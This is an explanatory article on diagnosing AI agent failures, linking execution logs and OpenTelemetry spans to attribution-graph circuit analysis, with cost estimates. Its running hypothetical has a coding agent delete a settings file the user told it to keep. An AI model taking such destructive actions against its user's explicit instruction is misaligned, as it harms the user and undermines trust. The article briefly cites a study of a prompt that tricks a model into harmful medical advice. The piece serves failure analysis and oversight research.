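# Tracing AI agent failures from execution logs down to circuits inside single model calls

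## The problem: long agent runs and tools that explain one token

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. The model writes a command, ordinary software executes it, and the result goes into the model's next prompt. This repeats until the task ends or somebody stops it. Agents write code, browse websites and operate business software. Their failures can be hard to diagnose because the mistake that caused one may come dozens of steps before anyone notices a problem.

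Tracing such a failure means working backwards from the bad outcome to the moment in the run that caused it, and then to the computation inside the model at that moment. Engineers have decent tools for recording the run. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how the internal parts of a neural network produce its behaviour, have tools for examining the computation. The difficulty is that a record can cover millions of words' worth of activity, while the most detailed interpretability tool explains the computation behind only one word, or part of a word, at a time.

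### Agents, logs and features

The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agentic language model as a model plus a *harness*. The harness is the code that builds each prompt, processes the answer, runs the tools and starts the next round. A *call* is one request to the model, including the full prompt and the output. An *episode* is one complete run on a task. Models read and write text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. The model keeps no memory between calls, so at call 300 it can use information about what happened at call 3 only if the prompt includes it.

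While an episode runs, logging software records each operation as a *span*, with a start time, an end time, some attributes and a link to its parent, the operation that started it. OpenTelemetry's conventions for AI applications, a shared vocabulary for monitoring data, represent each model call and each tool call as a span, as *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes. The parent links join the spans into a tree, the *execution log*, which engineers call a trace.

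The data inside a call are the model's *activations*, a long list of numbers computed for each token at each layer. A single number rarely means much by itself, so researchers look for *features*, directions in the activations that often correspond to a recognisable concept. To find them, they train a second network, a *sparse autoencoder*, to rewrite the activations as a small number of active features. A *transcoder* is a similar network that uses sparse features to imitate the model's MLP layers, one of the two main kinds of processing block in these models. With transcoders, researchers can calculate how one feature affects another.

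An *attribution graph* combines those effects for one prompt, showing which active features influenced which others and how they made a chosen output token more or less likely. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), at the AI company Anthropic, used such graphs to study simple behaviours of an 18-layer model. Researchers search a graph for a *circuit*, a connected part that performs a recognisable computation. The graphs are incomplete even for the one token they cover. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) says only that they "(partially)" reveal the steps behind an output.

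### An invented episode

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to tidy up a software project and tells it to keep an old settings file, but the agent deletes the file anyway. The episode has 400 model calls, averaging 10,000 prompt tokens and 500 output tokens each, so the model reads 4 million tokens and writes 200,000. This example and its numbers are invented.

That run is long but plausible. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) describes typical executions of tens to a few hundred spans and gives 64 for a representative run. The invented episode would have 400 spans for its model calls alone, not counting tools.

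Suppose also that the delete command appears at call 312, and that at call 140 the model had written a clean-up plan that included removing old settings files. Nothing in between looks wrong. The agent works through its plan, and every tool reports success.

The log of this episode contains the user's instruction, the plan and the delete command, with timestamps, but it does not show how the model got from a prompt containing that instruction (if it was still there) to a plan that ignored it. More generally, *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) argues that a stale memory record at step 3 can surface as a failure at step 18, and that standard spans do not capture where a piece of reasoning came from. A log may include the reasoning the model wrote out before acting, but that text is also model output, and the log does not show the computation that produced it. *Engineering Reliable Coding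 Agents* (2026) warns that even a complete record does not establish why a run failed, since the same record can support several causal explanations.

Circuit analysis has the opposite problem. The model wrote 200,000 tokens, so there are 200,000 possible attribution graphs. A person has to interpret each one, so nobody is going to analyze them all. Looking at features without building graphs takes less work, but *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) points out that the number of active features also rises linearly with the length of the text. For example, a sparse autoencoder that keeps about 64 features active per token, a setting researchers have used on a 7-billion-parameter model, yields about 640,000 feature activations at one layer of a single call with a 10,000-token prompt.

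### The staged search

The search can therefore run in five stages, starting with coarse methods that need little compute and ending with those that need the most. Each stage examines only what the previous one kept.

1. Logging. The input is the episode as it runs. The output is the execution log, which has to include the exact prompt and output of every call if the later stages are to work.
2. Finding suspect calls. The input is the log. A person, a language model acting as a judge, or a cheap measurement of the model's activations ranks the calls. The output is a short list of calls that deserve a closer look.
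3. Narrowing to turns or tokens. The input is a suspect call, which an engineer runs again on the same model while recording activations. The output is a few messages, sentences or tokens in the prompt that seem to have mattered, together with the output token at which the decision falls. At call 312 that could be the first token of the file's name.
4. Tracing the circuit. The input is one prompt and one chosen output token. The output is an attribution graph, and from it a hypothesis about which features produced the token.
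5. Testing by intervention. The input is the hypothesis. The researcher changes the features in question, for instance by *ablation*, which means removing a feature while the model runs, and checks whether the output changes as the hypothesis predicts. The output is an explanation that has survived a test, or one that has failed it.

If the early stages leave three calls and two output tokens in each, six graphs are enough instead of 200,000. But anything an early filter discards never reaches the later stages, so each filter needs high *recall*, the share of truly relevant items that it keeps.

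Access also limits who can do this. Anyone with the log can attempt the second stage, at least by reading the text. Recording and altering activations requires the model's weights, which outsiders have only for openly released models. Circuit tracing also requires transcoders for that particular model, and *circuit-tracer*, an open-source PyPI package for computing attribution graphs, needs them to be trained already.

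Several groups already narrow the search in steps within one part of the problem. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) describes a procedure for tracing a failed multi-agent run to a subtask, then an agent, then a single step. *The Why Behind the Action* (2026) first finds the components of a run that most influenced an action and then the sentences within them. Both procedures end at a piece of text, either a step in the run or a sentence. The staged search continues from there into the model's activations. Most of the practical difficulty lies in this move, because it requires choosing the right model call and having a log detailed enough to recreate it.

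### Which call, and why there

Logging and the search for suspect calls identify which call mattered, while the later stages explain why the model produced its output in that call. People easily confuse these two questions.

The "which" question is usually called *failure attribution*. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines it precisely. A failed run is a transcript H = (h₁, h₂, …, hₙ), where each hᵢ is the output of one agent at step i. Human annotators have marked one step, e, as the earliest whose error ultimately causes the failure. This step is also commonly called the *decisive step*, the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failed run into a success. An attribution method takes H and returns a guess, ê, and it succeeds only if ê = e.

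In the invented episode, the visible damage is in call 312, but the decisive call is probably 140, where correcting the plan would have saved the file. An engineer who traces the circuit behind the delete command may find only a model following its own plan. *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Agents*, a position paper by Aghzal, Geva, Stein and Yao of George Mason University and Tel Aviv University, makes this point. It describes a case in which a wrong decision comes k steps before the bad outcome and all k steps execute properly, so an analyst who looks at the end of the run examines the wrong computation.

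Finding step e is hard even with strong models as judges. Zheng and colleagues prompted twelve models directly, and the highest accuracy at naming the right step was 52% on transcripts averaging 9 steps and 39% on transcripts averaging 29 steps. A run of 400 calls is far longer than these transcripts.

The "why" question applies to successes as well as failures. *The Why Behind the Action* distinguishes it from failure attribution because methods that look for an error have nothing to find when an agent does something odd without causing a failure, though someone may still want to know what drove the action.

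Often the prompt explains why the model acted as it did, so no circuit is needed. In our invented example, the model writes 200,000 tokens over 400 calls. A harness that kept all of them in the conversation would send prompts averaging about 100,000 tokens. These prompts average 10,000, so the harness must be dropping or summarising most of the older material. If a summary made before call 140 left out the instruction to keep the file, the model did not receive that instruction at call 140. The engineer can confirm this from the log alone and should then fix the harness.

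If the instruction was in the prompt, the log isn't enough to explain why the model didn't follow it. A feature for "keep this file" may have been active but outweighed by a stronger influence, or the instruction may have had no effect on the plan. The log would contain the same text in both cases, so telling them apart requires looking at the model's activations.

This last step could let engineers watch directly for the mechanism behind a failure. Aghzal and colleagues argue in their position paper that behavioural tests show that and when an agent fails but not why, and that they may not reliably catch a rare failure. Engineers can still use such tests to find failures, retrain the agent and test again, so tracing the mechanism may not be worth the trouble. The hope that it will help is reasonable but so far mostly unproven. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*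 (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) reports the group's own case study of a web agent that tried to use page elements that did not exist. A simple classifier trained on the activations could predict the error fairly well before the model had written a single token, but the researchers still could not explain how the model arrived at the error.

### Separate parts, no published whole

Researchers have tested the stages separately, but no published system appears to run all of them, from the log of a long episode to a tested circuit inside one of its model calls.

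Most work on agent execution logs does not examine what happens inside the model. *Explainability in Traditional and Agentic AI Systems* (2026) derives its explanations from execution logs and explicitly excludes model internals. *AgentTrace* (2026), a logging framework, notes that research on agents' internal reasoning remains separate from the monitoring of running systems. *Agent System Operations* (2026) suggests adding data from inside the model to that monitoring as future work.

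Work on internals tends to start with a call already known to be of interest. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) studies the mechanism behind one kind of decision within a call. The web-agent study used 300 real episodes with 2,071 actions, but it didn't have to search them for the bad calls. The harness gave the model a list of the possible actions on each page, and any action missing from the list counted as a failure, so a simple comparison picked out the bad calls. That comparison wouldn't catch the deleted file, because deleting files is a valid action and was wrong only because of something the user had said much earlier.

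A few projects come closer. *Opening the Black Box*, a QCon AI talk on a tool named Kiji Inspector, presents what its speaker calls an end-to-end interpretability pipeline, from raw agent interactions to sparse-autoencoder features that explain why an agent selected a tool. The pipeline is end-to-end in a narrower sense, because the steps the speaker lists do not include finding the call that ruined an episode or tracing a circuit. *Position*, a paper by Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, proposes light monitoring of agents, with deeper analysis when the risk warrants it. This resembles the staged search, but it is a framework rather than a working chain.

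*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) probably comes closest to the full search. It extends circuit tracing from a single call to the loop in which an agent writes, manages and reads its memory, and attributes a silent failure to the operation that caused it. But it searches only the operations of a known loop, which is a much smaller task than searching 400 calls of arbitrary work.

No published work runs the whole chain, though an AI company could be doing so in-house. The public evidence consists of error rates for single stages, measured on different models and tasks, so nobody outside such a company can say how often the full search would find the right model call and then explain it correctly.

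## What an attribution graph computes and what it costs

Most later work on attribution graphs builds on a method that Ameisen and colleagues published in *Circuit Tracing* in March 2025. They tested it on their 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from October 2024. Their numbers may not hold for newer models.

### A copy of the model with readable parts

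A language model of this kind alternates between attention layers, which move information from one token to another, and MLP layers, which process the information at each token separately. Both read from and add to a running total called the *residual stream*. MLP layers consist of neurons, and a typical neuron is a poor unit for an explanation because it responds to several unrelated things.

So Ameisen and colleagues trained a *cross-layer transcoder* to do the MLP layers' work with sparse features. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and switches on only if its input passes a threshold. It can then write to the MLP output at that layer and at every later layer. The transcoder's imitation of the MLP output at layer ℓ is

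ŷ(ℓ) = Σ W(k→ℓ) · a(k), summed over all layers k ≤ ℓ

where a(k) is the list of feature activations at layer k, and W(k→ℓ) holds the learned weights with which those features write to layer ℓ. Training minimises the squared difference between ŷ(ℓ) and the real MLP output, plus a penalty that keeps most features switched off. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, of which 88 on average were active at any one token. For Haiku the figures were 30 million and 235.

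Letting a feature write to many layers shortens the explanation. A simpler *per-layer transcoder* imitates one layer at a time, so a concept that persists through several layers appears as a chain of near-identical features. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" the per-layer version produced a path of seven Copenhagen features, while the cross-layer version collapsed them into features at layer 1. But in the per-layer graph, Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other from layer to layer, and if the real model does that too, the cross-layer graph does not show it.

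Replacing all the MLP layers with the transcoder gives a *replacement model*. With the largest transcoder, the 18-layer replacement model chose the same top token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded easy cases by using only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, but 50% is still low for a model meant to stand in for the original. Small errors at each layer compound in the layers above.

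The graph therefore describes a patched version, the *local replacement model*, which researchers build anew for each prompt. They run the original model on the prompt, record what the transcoder gets wrong at every layer and token, and add those differences back as constants called *error terms*. They also hold fixed the original run's attention patterns, which set how much each token draws on each earlier token, and the denominators the model uses to normalise (rescale) its activations. The patched model gives exactly the original's output on that prompt because the researchers have added back everything that was missing, so the match is no evidence that the two models reach the output in the same way.

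### What an edge means

With attention and normalisation fixed, the only nonlinear steps left are the features' own thresholds. Everything between one feature and the next is multiplication and addition, so the direct effect of a source s on a target t has a simple formula:

A(s→t) = a(s) · w(s→t)

Here a(s) is the source's activation on this prompt, and w(s→t) is the linear weight from the source to the target, summed over every path through the residual stream and attention heads that doesn't pass through another feature. The edges into a target sum to its input before the threshold is applied.

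In call 312 of the invented episode, the agent deletes the settings file. Suppose a "clean-up plan" feature has an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.5 into a feature that promotes the file's name, while a "keep this file" feature has an activation of 2 and a weight of −0.4 into the same feature. Multiplying each activation by its weight gives edges of 1.5 and −0.8. If nothing else feeds into that feature, its total input is 0.7, which is positive because the plan's contribution outweighs the instruction's.

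Besides features, the graph has nodes for the prompt's tokens, the candidate output tokens and the error terms. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a trace that reaches one stops there. In one case from Ameisen and colleagues, a user used scrambled spelling to ask for malware, and Haiku refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so they couldn't trace where the refusal came from. They think the transcoder did badly because the text was so unlike typical prompts. Agent prompts are full of file paths and raw tool output, so the same thing could happen often with them, depending on what text the transcoder was trained on.

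The graph also contains only active features by default. If something in the prompt had completely suppressed the "keep this file" feature, the graph would not include it, even though the suppression might be the whole explanation. To find such a feature, researchers compare two similar prompts and look for features active in only one. For call 312, the engineer could remove the plan from the prompt and see which features become active.

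### Pruning the graph and checking it

About a hundred features are active at each token, and even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Nobody can read that, so Ameisen and colleagues prune. They take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1, which gives a matrix M. The influence of one node on another along all paths, direct and indirect, is then

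B = M + M² + M³ + … = (I − M)⁻¹ − I

where M² covers paths of two steps, M³ paths of three, and I is the identity matrix. They rank nodes by their total influence on the output and keep the top ones until these account for about 80% of it. They then prune the remaining edges in a similar way, keeping about 98%. This typically cuts the nodes tenfold and the edges about 500-fold, and costs about 20% of the behaviour explained. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

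A researcher then groups features with similar roles into *supernodes* and labels each one, which makes the diagram small enough to discuss. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), the companion paper about Haiku, shows such a diagram for the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The diagram runs from "Dallas" to "Texas", and from "Texas" and "capital" to "say Austin".

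Such a diagram comes from the patched copy, so it is a hypothesis about the original model. The researchers test it by changing features inside the original model. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened while "say a capital" stayed about the same, as the diagram predicts. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

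Across 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs and compared the effects on other features with the influence scores. The rank correlation was a decent 0.72, where 1 would be perfect agreement. But while the copy and the original responded in similar directions one layer after a change (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. Some confirmations are also nearly automatic. If feature A has a direct edge to feature B, suppressing A will almost always weaken B because of how the researchers run the test. Checking whether the effect continues to a later feature C and to the output is more informative.

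### Why the graph omits where the model looked

An attention head computes how much each token should draw on each earlier token, and it copies information from those earlier tokens. The local replacement model holds those amounts fixed, so its edges capture the information that moved but not why it came from a particular token.

This matters little for some behaviours, but for others, Ameisen and colleagues write, it makes the graphs "essentially useless". In one of their examples, Haiku continues the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has edges from the earlier "Sally" to the output, so it shows that the model copied the word. It leaves out the more interesting part, which is that the model attended to that word because it had followed "Aunt" before. For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the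 graph traces the answer "B" back to the letter B in the list of options but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the correct answer.

An agent's call may well be one of the cases that attribution graphs handle badly. At call 312, the model probably copied the file's name from the plan or from a directory listing earlier in the prompt. A graph for the first token of that name would have strong edges from the earlier mention to the output. Those edges would be accurate but not much help, because the engineer wants to know why the model drew on the plan and not on the user's instruction. The graph can't explain that because it treats attention as fixed. Interventions on features can't explain it either, since the researchers hold attention fixed during those too.

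Explaining attention would mean attributing it to pairs of features, one at the attending token and one at the token it attends to. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features. Kamath and colleagues (2025) developed a method for tracing attention through interactions between features. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites this method, but its own system for labelling graphs still leaves it out.

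### Training, computing, storing and reading

The bill for a graph has four parts, and they grow at different rates.

The transcoder has to be trained once for each model. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that this takes about 210 hours on one H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip, for a transcoder with 2 million features on the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, Google's small open model. For the 9-billion-parameter version, with 5 million features and three times as much training text, they estimate about 3,844 hours. That much chip time is expensive for a university group but not for an AI company. A team that moves its agent to a new model has to train another transcoder, unless somebody has released a suitable one.

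Arora and colleagues avoid training transcoders by building graphs directly from MLP neurons. They cite their earlier work, which found that neuron circuits are about as sparse as those made from sparse-autoencoder features. On the measures that Ameisen and colleagues used, however, raw neurons did substantially worse than either kind of transcoder.

To compute a graph, the software runs a *backward pass* for each target node, including every active feature. The pass works back through the model to find how much every earlier node contributed to the target. The computation required grows linearly with the number of active features, but faster than linearly with prompt length. Doubling the prompt doubles the number of features and at least doubles the work in each backward pass, so the total grows at least fourfold.

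For memory, the simplest comparison is between a short test prompt and one call from the invented episode, assuming 100 active features per token.

| | 20-token prompt | 10,000-token prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Active features | 2,000 | 1 million |
| Pairs of features | 2 million | 500 billion (5 × 10¹¹) |
| Storage at 4 bytes per pair | 8 megabytes | 2 terabytes |

These are upper limits because an edge can only run from an earlier layer to a later one and never backwards in the text. This rules out about half of the pairs if the features are spread evenly over the layers. A terabyte is still far more than one chip can hold, and Haiku's 235 features per token would increase the memory needed to over five times as much.

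For longer prompts, an engineer can avoid computing the full graph by using a greedy method that Ameisen and colleagues describe. It starts at the output token, finds the nodes with the most influence on it, traces back from those, updates the ranking and repeats until it reaches a set number of nodes. With a limit of 8,192 features, this takes about 8,000 backward passes instead of a million, and the edges among the chosen features fit in under 300 megabytes.

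But 8,192 features are only 0.8% of the million. That may be enough, because influence tends to be concentrated, and the features behind a file name are probably a tiny fraction of those active across 10,000 tokens. The limit may also exclude a weak "keep this file" feature at the far end of the prompt. The pruning results don't settle whether 8,192 features are enough, since they come from short sequences. Even at those lengths, Ameisen and colleagues limited their evaluation to 260 prompts because generating graphs took a lot of compute.

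Reading is the worst of the four. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) say in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* that fully annotating one graph takes one to two researcher-hours, a figure they take from the companion paper. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successes captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. If the failures take as long to read as the successes, one useful explanation takes about four to eight researcher-hours.

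Much of the computation for the invented episode's 200,000 output tokens can be shared, because the edges among a prompt's features are the same for every output token in that call. Much less of the reading can be shared, since each token has its own pruned graph. At one to two hours each, 200,000 graphs would take one person 100 to 200 years of full-time work to read. A good staged search would leave six graphs, which would take six to twelve hours. At Haiku's success rate, one or two of them would be informative. Nobody has measured that rate on agents' calls, where it could easily be lower.

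### Graphs that nobody reads

Training a classifier on attribution graphs can avoid the work of reading them by hand. *CodeCircuit* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) built a graph for each line of code in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2's solutions to short programming tasks. It reduced each graph to statistics, such as the number of active features, the density of the edges and the ratio of error-node influence to feature influence, and trained a classifier to predict from them whether the line was correct.

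The usual score for such a classifier is AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random faulty line above a random correct one, so guessing scores 50%. The classifier scored 80% on Python, 72% on C++ and 68% on Java, while methods based on the model's confidence mostly scored between 50% and 58%. So the graphs contain some information about errors that the output probabilities don't. The labels came from another language model, GPT-4o, rather than from running the code, which weakens the result a bit.

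The classifier would be a poor filter for a staged search, because to catch 95% of the faulty lines it also has to flag 78% to 81% of the correct ones. It transfers badly too, scoring between 53% and 62% when trained on one language and tested on another. That seems not far above guessing, though He and colleagues call it robust generalisation. It's also odd to screen with the most compute-intensive measurement available, when less intensive measurements of the activations might work as well.

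He and colleagues also used the graph to repair a bug. The model had written a binary search with the line "high = mid", which can make the loop run forever. Using the graph, they found a single feature that they interpreted as a "greedy matching" habit. When they switched it off and ran the model again, it wrote the correct line, "high = mid - 1". They present this as a proof of concept and describe only this case in detail, so it's hard to know how often this method works.

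### Letting a language model write the labels

Automated labelling is meant to reduce the time people spend reading graphs. Patel and colleagues used the open-source library circuit-tracer to build graphs for Gemma 2. They had GPT-5 mini describe each feature from example texts and then sort the descriptions into supernodes. This cost about 5 cents for a heavily pruned graph of 40 to 80 features and about 60 cents for one with 585. At those prices, labelling all 200,000 graphs of the invented episode would cost between $10,000 and $120,000, if pruned graphs from long prompts were no bigger than these.

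The labels work reasonably well on easy questions. The pipeline found the intermediate step (the state or country) in 97 of 100 questions like the Dallas one. On arithmetic, the labels were too coarse to capture structure that researchers already knew about. The pipeline also ignores each feature's layer and position and the edges between features, so an engineer gets a list of concepts and still has to work out how the model combined them.

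Patel and colleagues also tried something close to a small staged search. They annotated 1,000 graphs from Wikipedia snippets, had a language model rate them for interest, and read the ten that passed, two of which were interesting. In one, the prompt described a highway that begins to follow "the North", and river features were active although the text hadn't mentioned water. The model continued with "Fork", and further sampling gave "Fork of the Flathead River", so the model may already have been representing the river. Nobody read the other 990 graphs, so the filter's recall is unknown.

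Arora and colleagues automate more of the process. For each neuron in the graph, they measure which input tokens drove it and which output tokens it promoted, then group neurons that are similar on both counts. Language models write descriptions of each group, and another language model scores them by trying to predict the measurements from the descriptions. On the Dallas question, the model-written descriptions of what drove each group scored about the same as a human expert's (0.77 against 0.78), and their descriptions of what each group promoted scored higher (0.81 against 0.65). These scores show that the descriptions are informative to a language model, which may not be the same as being correct.

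Their more practical test was a prompt that tricks Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, into giving harmful medical advice. They traced about 150 variants of the prompt and sorted the neurons into 20 groups. The unmodified model gave harmful advice in 28% of its answers. When they switched off a group labelled "pills safety redirect", the rate rose to 88%, although 21% of the answers became incoherent. This is good evidence that the group did roughly what its label suggests.

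A person still has to choose the number of groups, and applying the same approach to call 312 would require someone to write variants of a 10,000-token prompt. Someone also has to decide which output token to trace, and labelling tools don't help with that decision.

### A claim to have solved the scaling problem

Uddin, Alam and Pasha (2026) claim much more in *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models*. They report extracting circuits from models of up to 70 billion parameters and reducing the computational complexity of the search from O(2ⁿ) to O(n² log n) for a graph with n nodes. Most of the difficulties above would shrink if that were the right comparison.

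O(2ⁿ) is the wrong comparison because it describes the time needed to try every possible subset of nodes, which attribution graphs never do. The method of Ameisen and colleagues runs one pass per active feature and then ranks the nodes by influence. The proof of the faster bound also contains an error. It equates b·log_b(n) with n, where b is the number of branches at each level of the search, but for a fixed b, b·log_b(n) grows far more slowly than n. More importantly, the theorem bounds the number of steps in a guided search but doesn't show that the search finds the same circuit as an exhaustive one would.

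Uddin and colleagues use the name "cross-layer transcoder" for a model that learns to reconstruct each layer's hidden state from features at that same layer, with an extra term for predicting the next layer's features. This is closer to a sparse autoencoder, and it doesn't give the exact linear edges described above. They trained it on 100 million tokens per model, including the 70-billion-parameter one, whereas the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model was trained on about 3 billion. They acknowledge several limitations, including missing attention circuits and the risk of circularity when the same kind of ablation both finds a circuit and validates it.

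The 70-billion-parameter result might still be real, and other groups should try to reproduce it. It would help with larger models, but agents are hard to trace mostly because their prompts are longer. With a million active features, n² log n is about 2 × 10¹³ steps per output token, roughly forty times the number of pairs in the table.

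## What a log must record for a call to be rerun

To trace a circuit in call 312, an engineer first has to recreate the model's activations as it generated the delete command. The model has no stored state after a call ends, so the inputs needed to recreate them have to come from the log. Most logs probably omit some of these inputs, because logging defaults usually leave out the text of prompts and outputs.

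### Span trees

The span tree comes from monitoring web services. One request to a large website can pass through many programs on many machines, and when the request is slow, engineers need to find out which program delayed it. *Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure* (Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues, 2010) describes Google's system for doing this, which joins the spans of one request into a tree. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, uses the same structure.

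Its conventions for generative AI include a name for each kind of operation. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines `invoke_agent`, which covers a run of the agent. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines `chat` for a call to a chat model and `execute_tool` for a tool. For calls 311 to 313 of the invented episode, the tree could look like this:

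```
invoke_agent  project-tidier
├── chat            call 311     9,700 tokens in, 350 out
├── execute_tool    list_files               succeeded
├── chat            call 312    10,200 tokens in, 480 out
├── execute_tool    run_command              succeeded
├── chat            call 313    10,700 tokens in, 290 out
└── execute_tool    run_tests                succeeded
```

All six operations have the same parent, so the tree's shape doesn't show that call 312 requested the command that ran after it. The model's output has an ID for each tool request, and the tool's span can include the same ID to link the command to the call. But no ID connects call 312 to the plan from call 140, so finding that connection requires searching the log's contents.

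A log made with default settings would have hardly any contents to search. For every model call, OpenTelemetry requires only the names of the operation and the provider, and recommends token counts and sampling settings. Messages, system instructions, tool definitions, tool arguments and tool results are opt-in. An engineer with a default log of this episode would see that `run_command` succeeded, but not that the command deleted a file.

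The default is reasonable because prompts are large and often contain private data. OpenTelemetry suggests recording content on the spans in settings such as pre-production testing, where volume is manageable and privacy rules allow it. For production systems with large volumes of data or sensitive data, it recommends keeping the content in separate storage with its own access controls and putting a reference on the span. Either arrangement allows a call to be rerun, as long as the content still exists at that point.

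The OpenTelemetry GenAI conventions are not stable yet. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that they moved to their own repository in June 2026, when version 1.42.0 of the core conventions came out. On 21 August that repository had no official release and still had the status "Development". Greptime (2026) lists changes in every version from 1.37 to 1.41, including a new name for the provider field, so a search of older logs may have to try both names.

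The conventions are also only a vocabulary, so a span exists only if software creates it. Wang, writing for a company that sells a *gateway* (a program that an agent's model calls pass through), notes that a gateway can't record tools the agent runs locally. If the engineer logged the episode only at such a gateway, all three `execute_tool` lines could be missing from the tree.

### One pass over the logged tokens

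A model's activations on a call depend on its weights and the tokens it reads. The only random step comes after the model has computed a probability for every possible next token, when the serving software samples one. The log contains the sampled tokens, so the engineer doesn't have to repeat the sampling.

In most language models, each token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it. The activations at layer ℓ and position t are then

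a(ℓ, t) = F(ℓ; x₁, x₂, …, xₜ; θ)

where x₁ to xₜ are the tokens up to that position, from both the prompt and the output, θ stands for the weights, and F is the model's computation up to that layer. The formula has no term for the sampling settings or the random seed. To recover the activations, the engineer joins the logged output to the end of the logged prompt and runs the whole sequence through the model once, which researchers call a *forward pass*. In the original run, the model wrote its output one token at a time, but each new token then became input for the next. The single pass therefore does the same computation, apart from small rounding differences.

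The activations at the position just before an output token produce that token. To study the first token of the file's name in call 312, the engineer needs the prompt and the output before that name. The forward pass also gives the probability that the model assigned to each logged token. If the first token of the file's name had a 3% probability, the deletion was partly bad luck in sampling, and a circuit for that token would explain only why the model gave it some probability.

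Someone could instead save the activations during the episode, but they take up far more space than tokens. A model the size of Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token in its residual stream. At 2 bytes per number, saving the residual stream after every layer takes about 262 kilobytes per token.

| | Token IDs | Activations |
|---|---|---|
| One call of 10,500 tokens | 42 kilobytes | 2.8 gigabytes |
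| The episode of 400 calls | 17 megabytes | 1.1 terabytes |

Storing the tokens and recomputing activations for a few suspect calls is much more practical than storing activations for every call, provided the exact model is still available.

Regenerating the output means giving the model the prompt and letting it write a new answer, so the log must also record the temperature, the other sampling settings and the state of the random number generator. Even these may not be enough to reproduce the original answer. OpenTelemetry describes requests with the same seed only as "more likely to return same result". One different token early in the answer can change everything after it, and the new answer may never mention the settings file. An engineer might still regenerate call 312 fifty times to estimate how often the model deletes the file, but that doesn't recover what happened in the logged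 run.

### Missing text

If the log has no content, the engineer can't rerun the call. Partial content is more dangerous, because the call will still run but may produce the wrong activations.

OpenTelemetry allows logging libraries to shorten individual messages while preserving the structure around them, so a truncated message can look complete. Comparing the recorded token count with the length of the logged text can reveal the gap. If the span for call 312 lists 10,200 input tokens and the logged text comes to only 7,000, about 3,200 tokens are missing. This check depends on an accurate count, which should include tokens that the provider reused from a cache.

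Some teams drop whole spans. Snowflake reports that teams often sample or discard agent data to save money, leaving gaps when they need the data most. Snowflake sells a product for storing this data, so it has an interest in the problem, but the problem is real. If a team keeps a random 10% of its episodes, about nine in ten failures are lost, and a rare failure may never be logged. As a partial remedy, OpenTelemetry lets a library pass the content to an upload routine, which the library should do even when the sampler drops the span.

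The log must also include the system prompt and tool definitions, because the model reads them as part of its input. OpenTelemetry advises against recording full tool definitions by default because they can be large. But leaving them out of a rerun changes the input, and any later token could have depended on them. The same definitions usually apply to a whole episode, so a team can store them once and refer to them from each span.

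Sometimes the agent's software never has the full prompt. Some services store the conversation on the provider's side, so the agent sends only its newest message and a conversation ID. A log made on the agent's side then contains only those two items, even though the model's input also included the earlier messages.

Hidden reasoning causes a similar gap, because some providers don't return the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. OpenTelemetry has a field for the number of reasoning tokens, which can show that reasoning is missing but can't be used to recover it. If 300 of the 480 output tokens in call 312 were hidden reasoning, a rerun using the full prompt and the full delete command would still be wrong, because it would skip the tokens in which the model may have decided to delete the file.

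The harness in this episode also drops or summarises older material between calls, so the prompt of call 312 can't be reconstructed by joining all the earlier messages and tool results. The log must therefore record each call's prompt as the model received it. The 400 full prompts repeat a lot of text, but they take up only about 16 megabytes as token IDs. If a model writes the summaries, the log must also include a span for each of those calls.

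### From text back to the same tokens

A complete record of the messages may not be enough to recover the tokens, because the serving software uses a template to join the messages into one text before a chat model reads them. It adds special markers where each turn begins and ends, and places the tool definitions somewhere in that text. A different version of the template can produce a different text from the same messages.

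Logging libraries can also alter the messages. Under OpenTelemetry's conventions, libraries should convert a tool call's arguments from text into a structured object when they can. This makes the log easier to search, but it can lose spaces, line breaks and other details that were in the original tokens.

A rerun can also differ from the original call in how its text is split into tokens. A *tokenizer* is the program that splits text into tokens and replaces each with a number, its *token ID*. It normally splits a given text the same way every time, but a model writes one token at a time and can produce the same text with a different split. For example, the model might write "settings" as "setting" and "s" even if the tokenizer has a single token for the whole word. If the log holds only text, the tokenizer will use the single token in the rerun, which will change the activations there and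 possibly at every later position.

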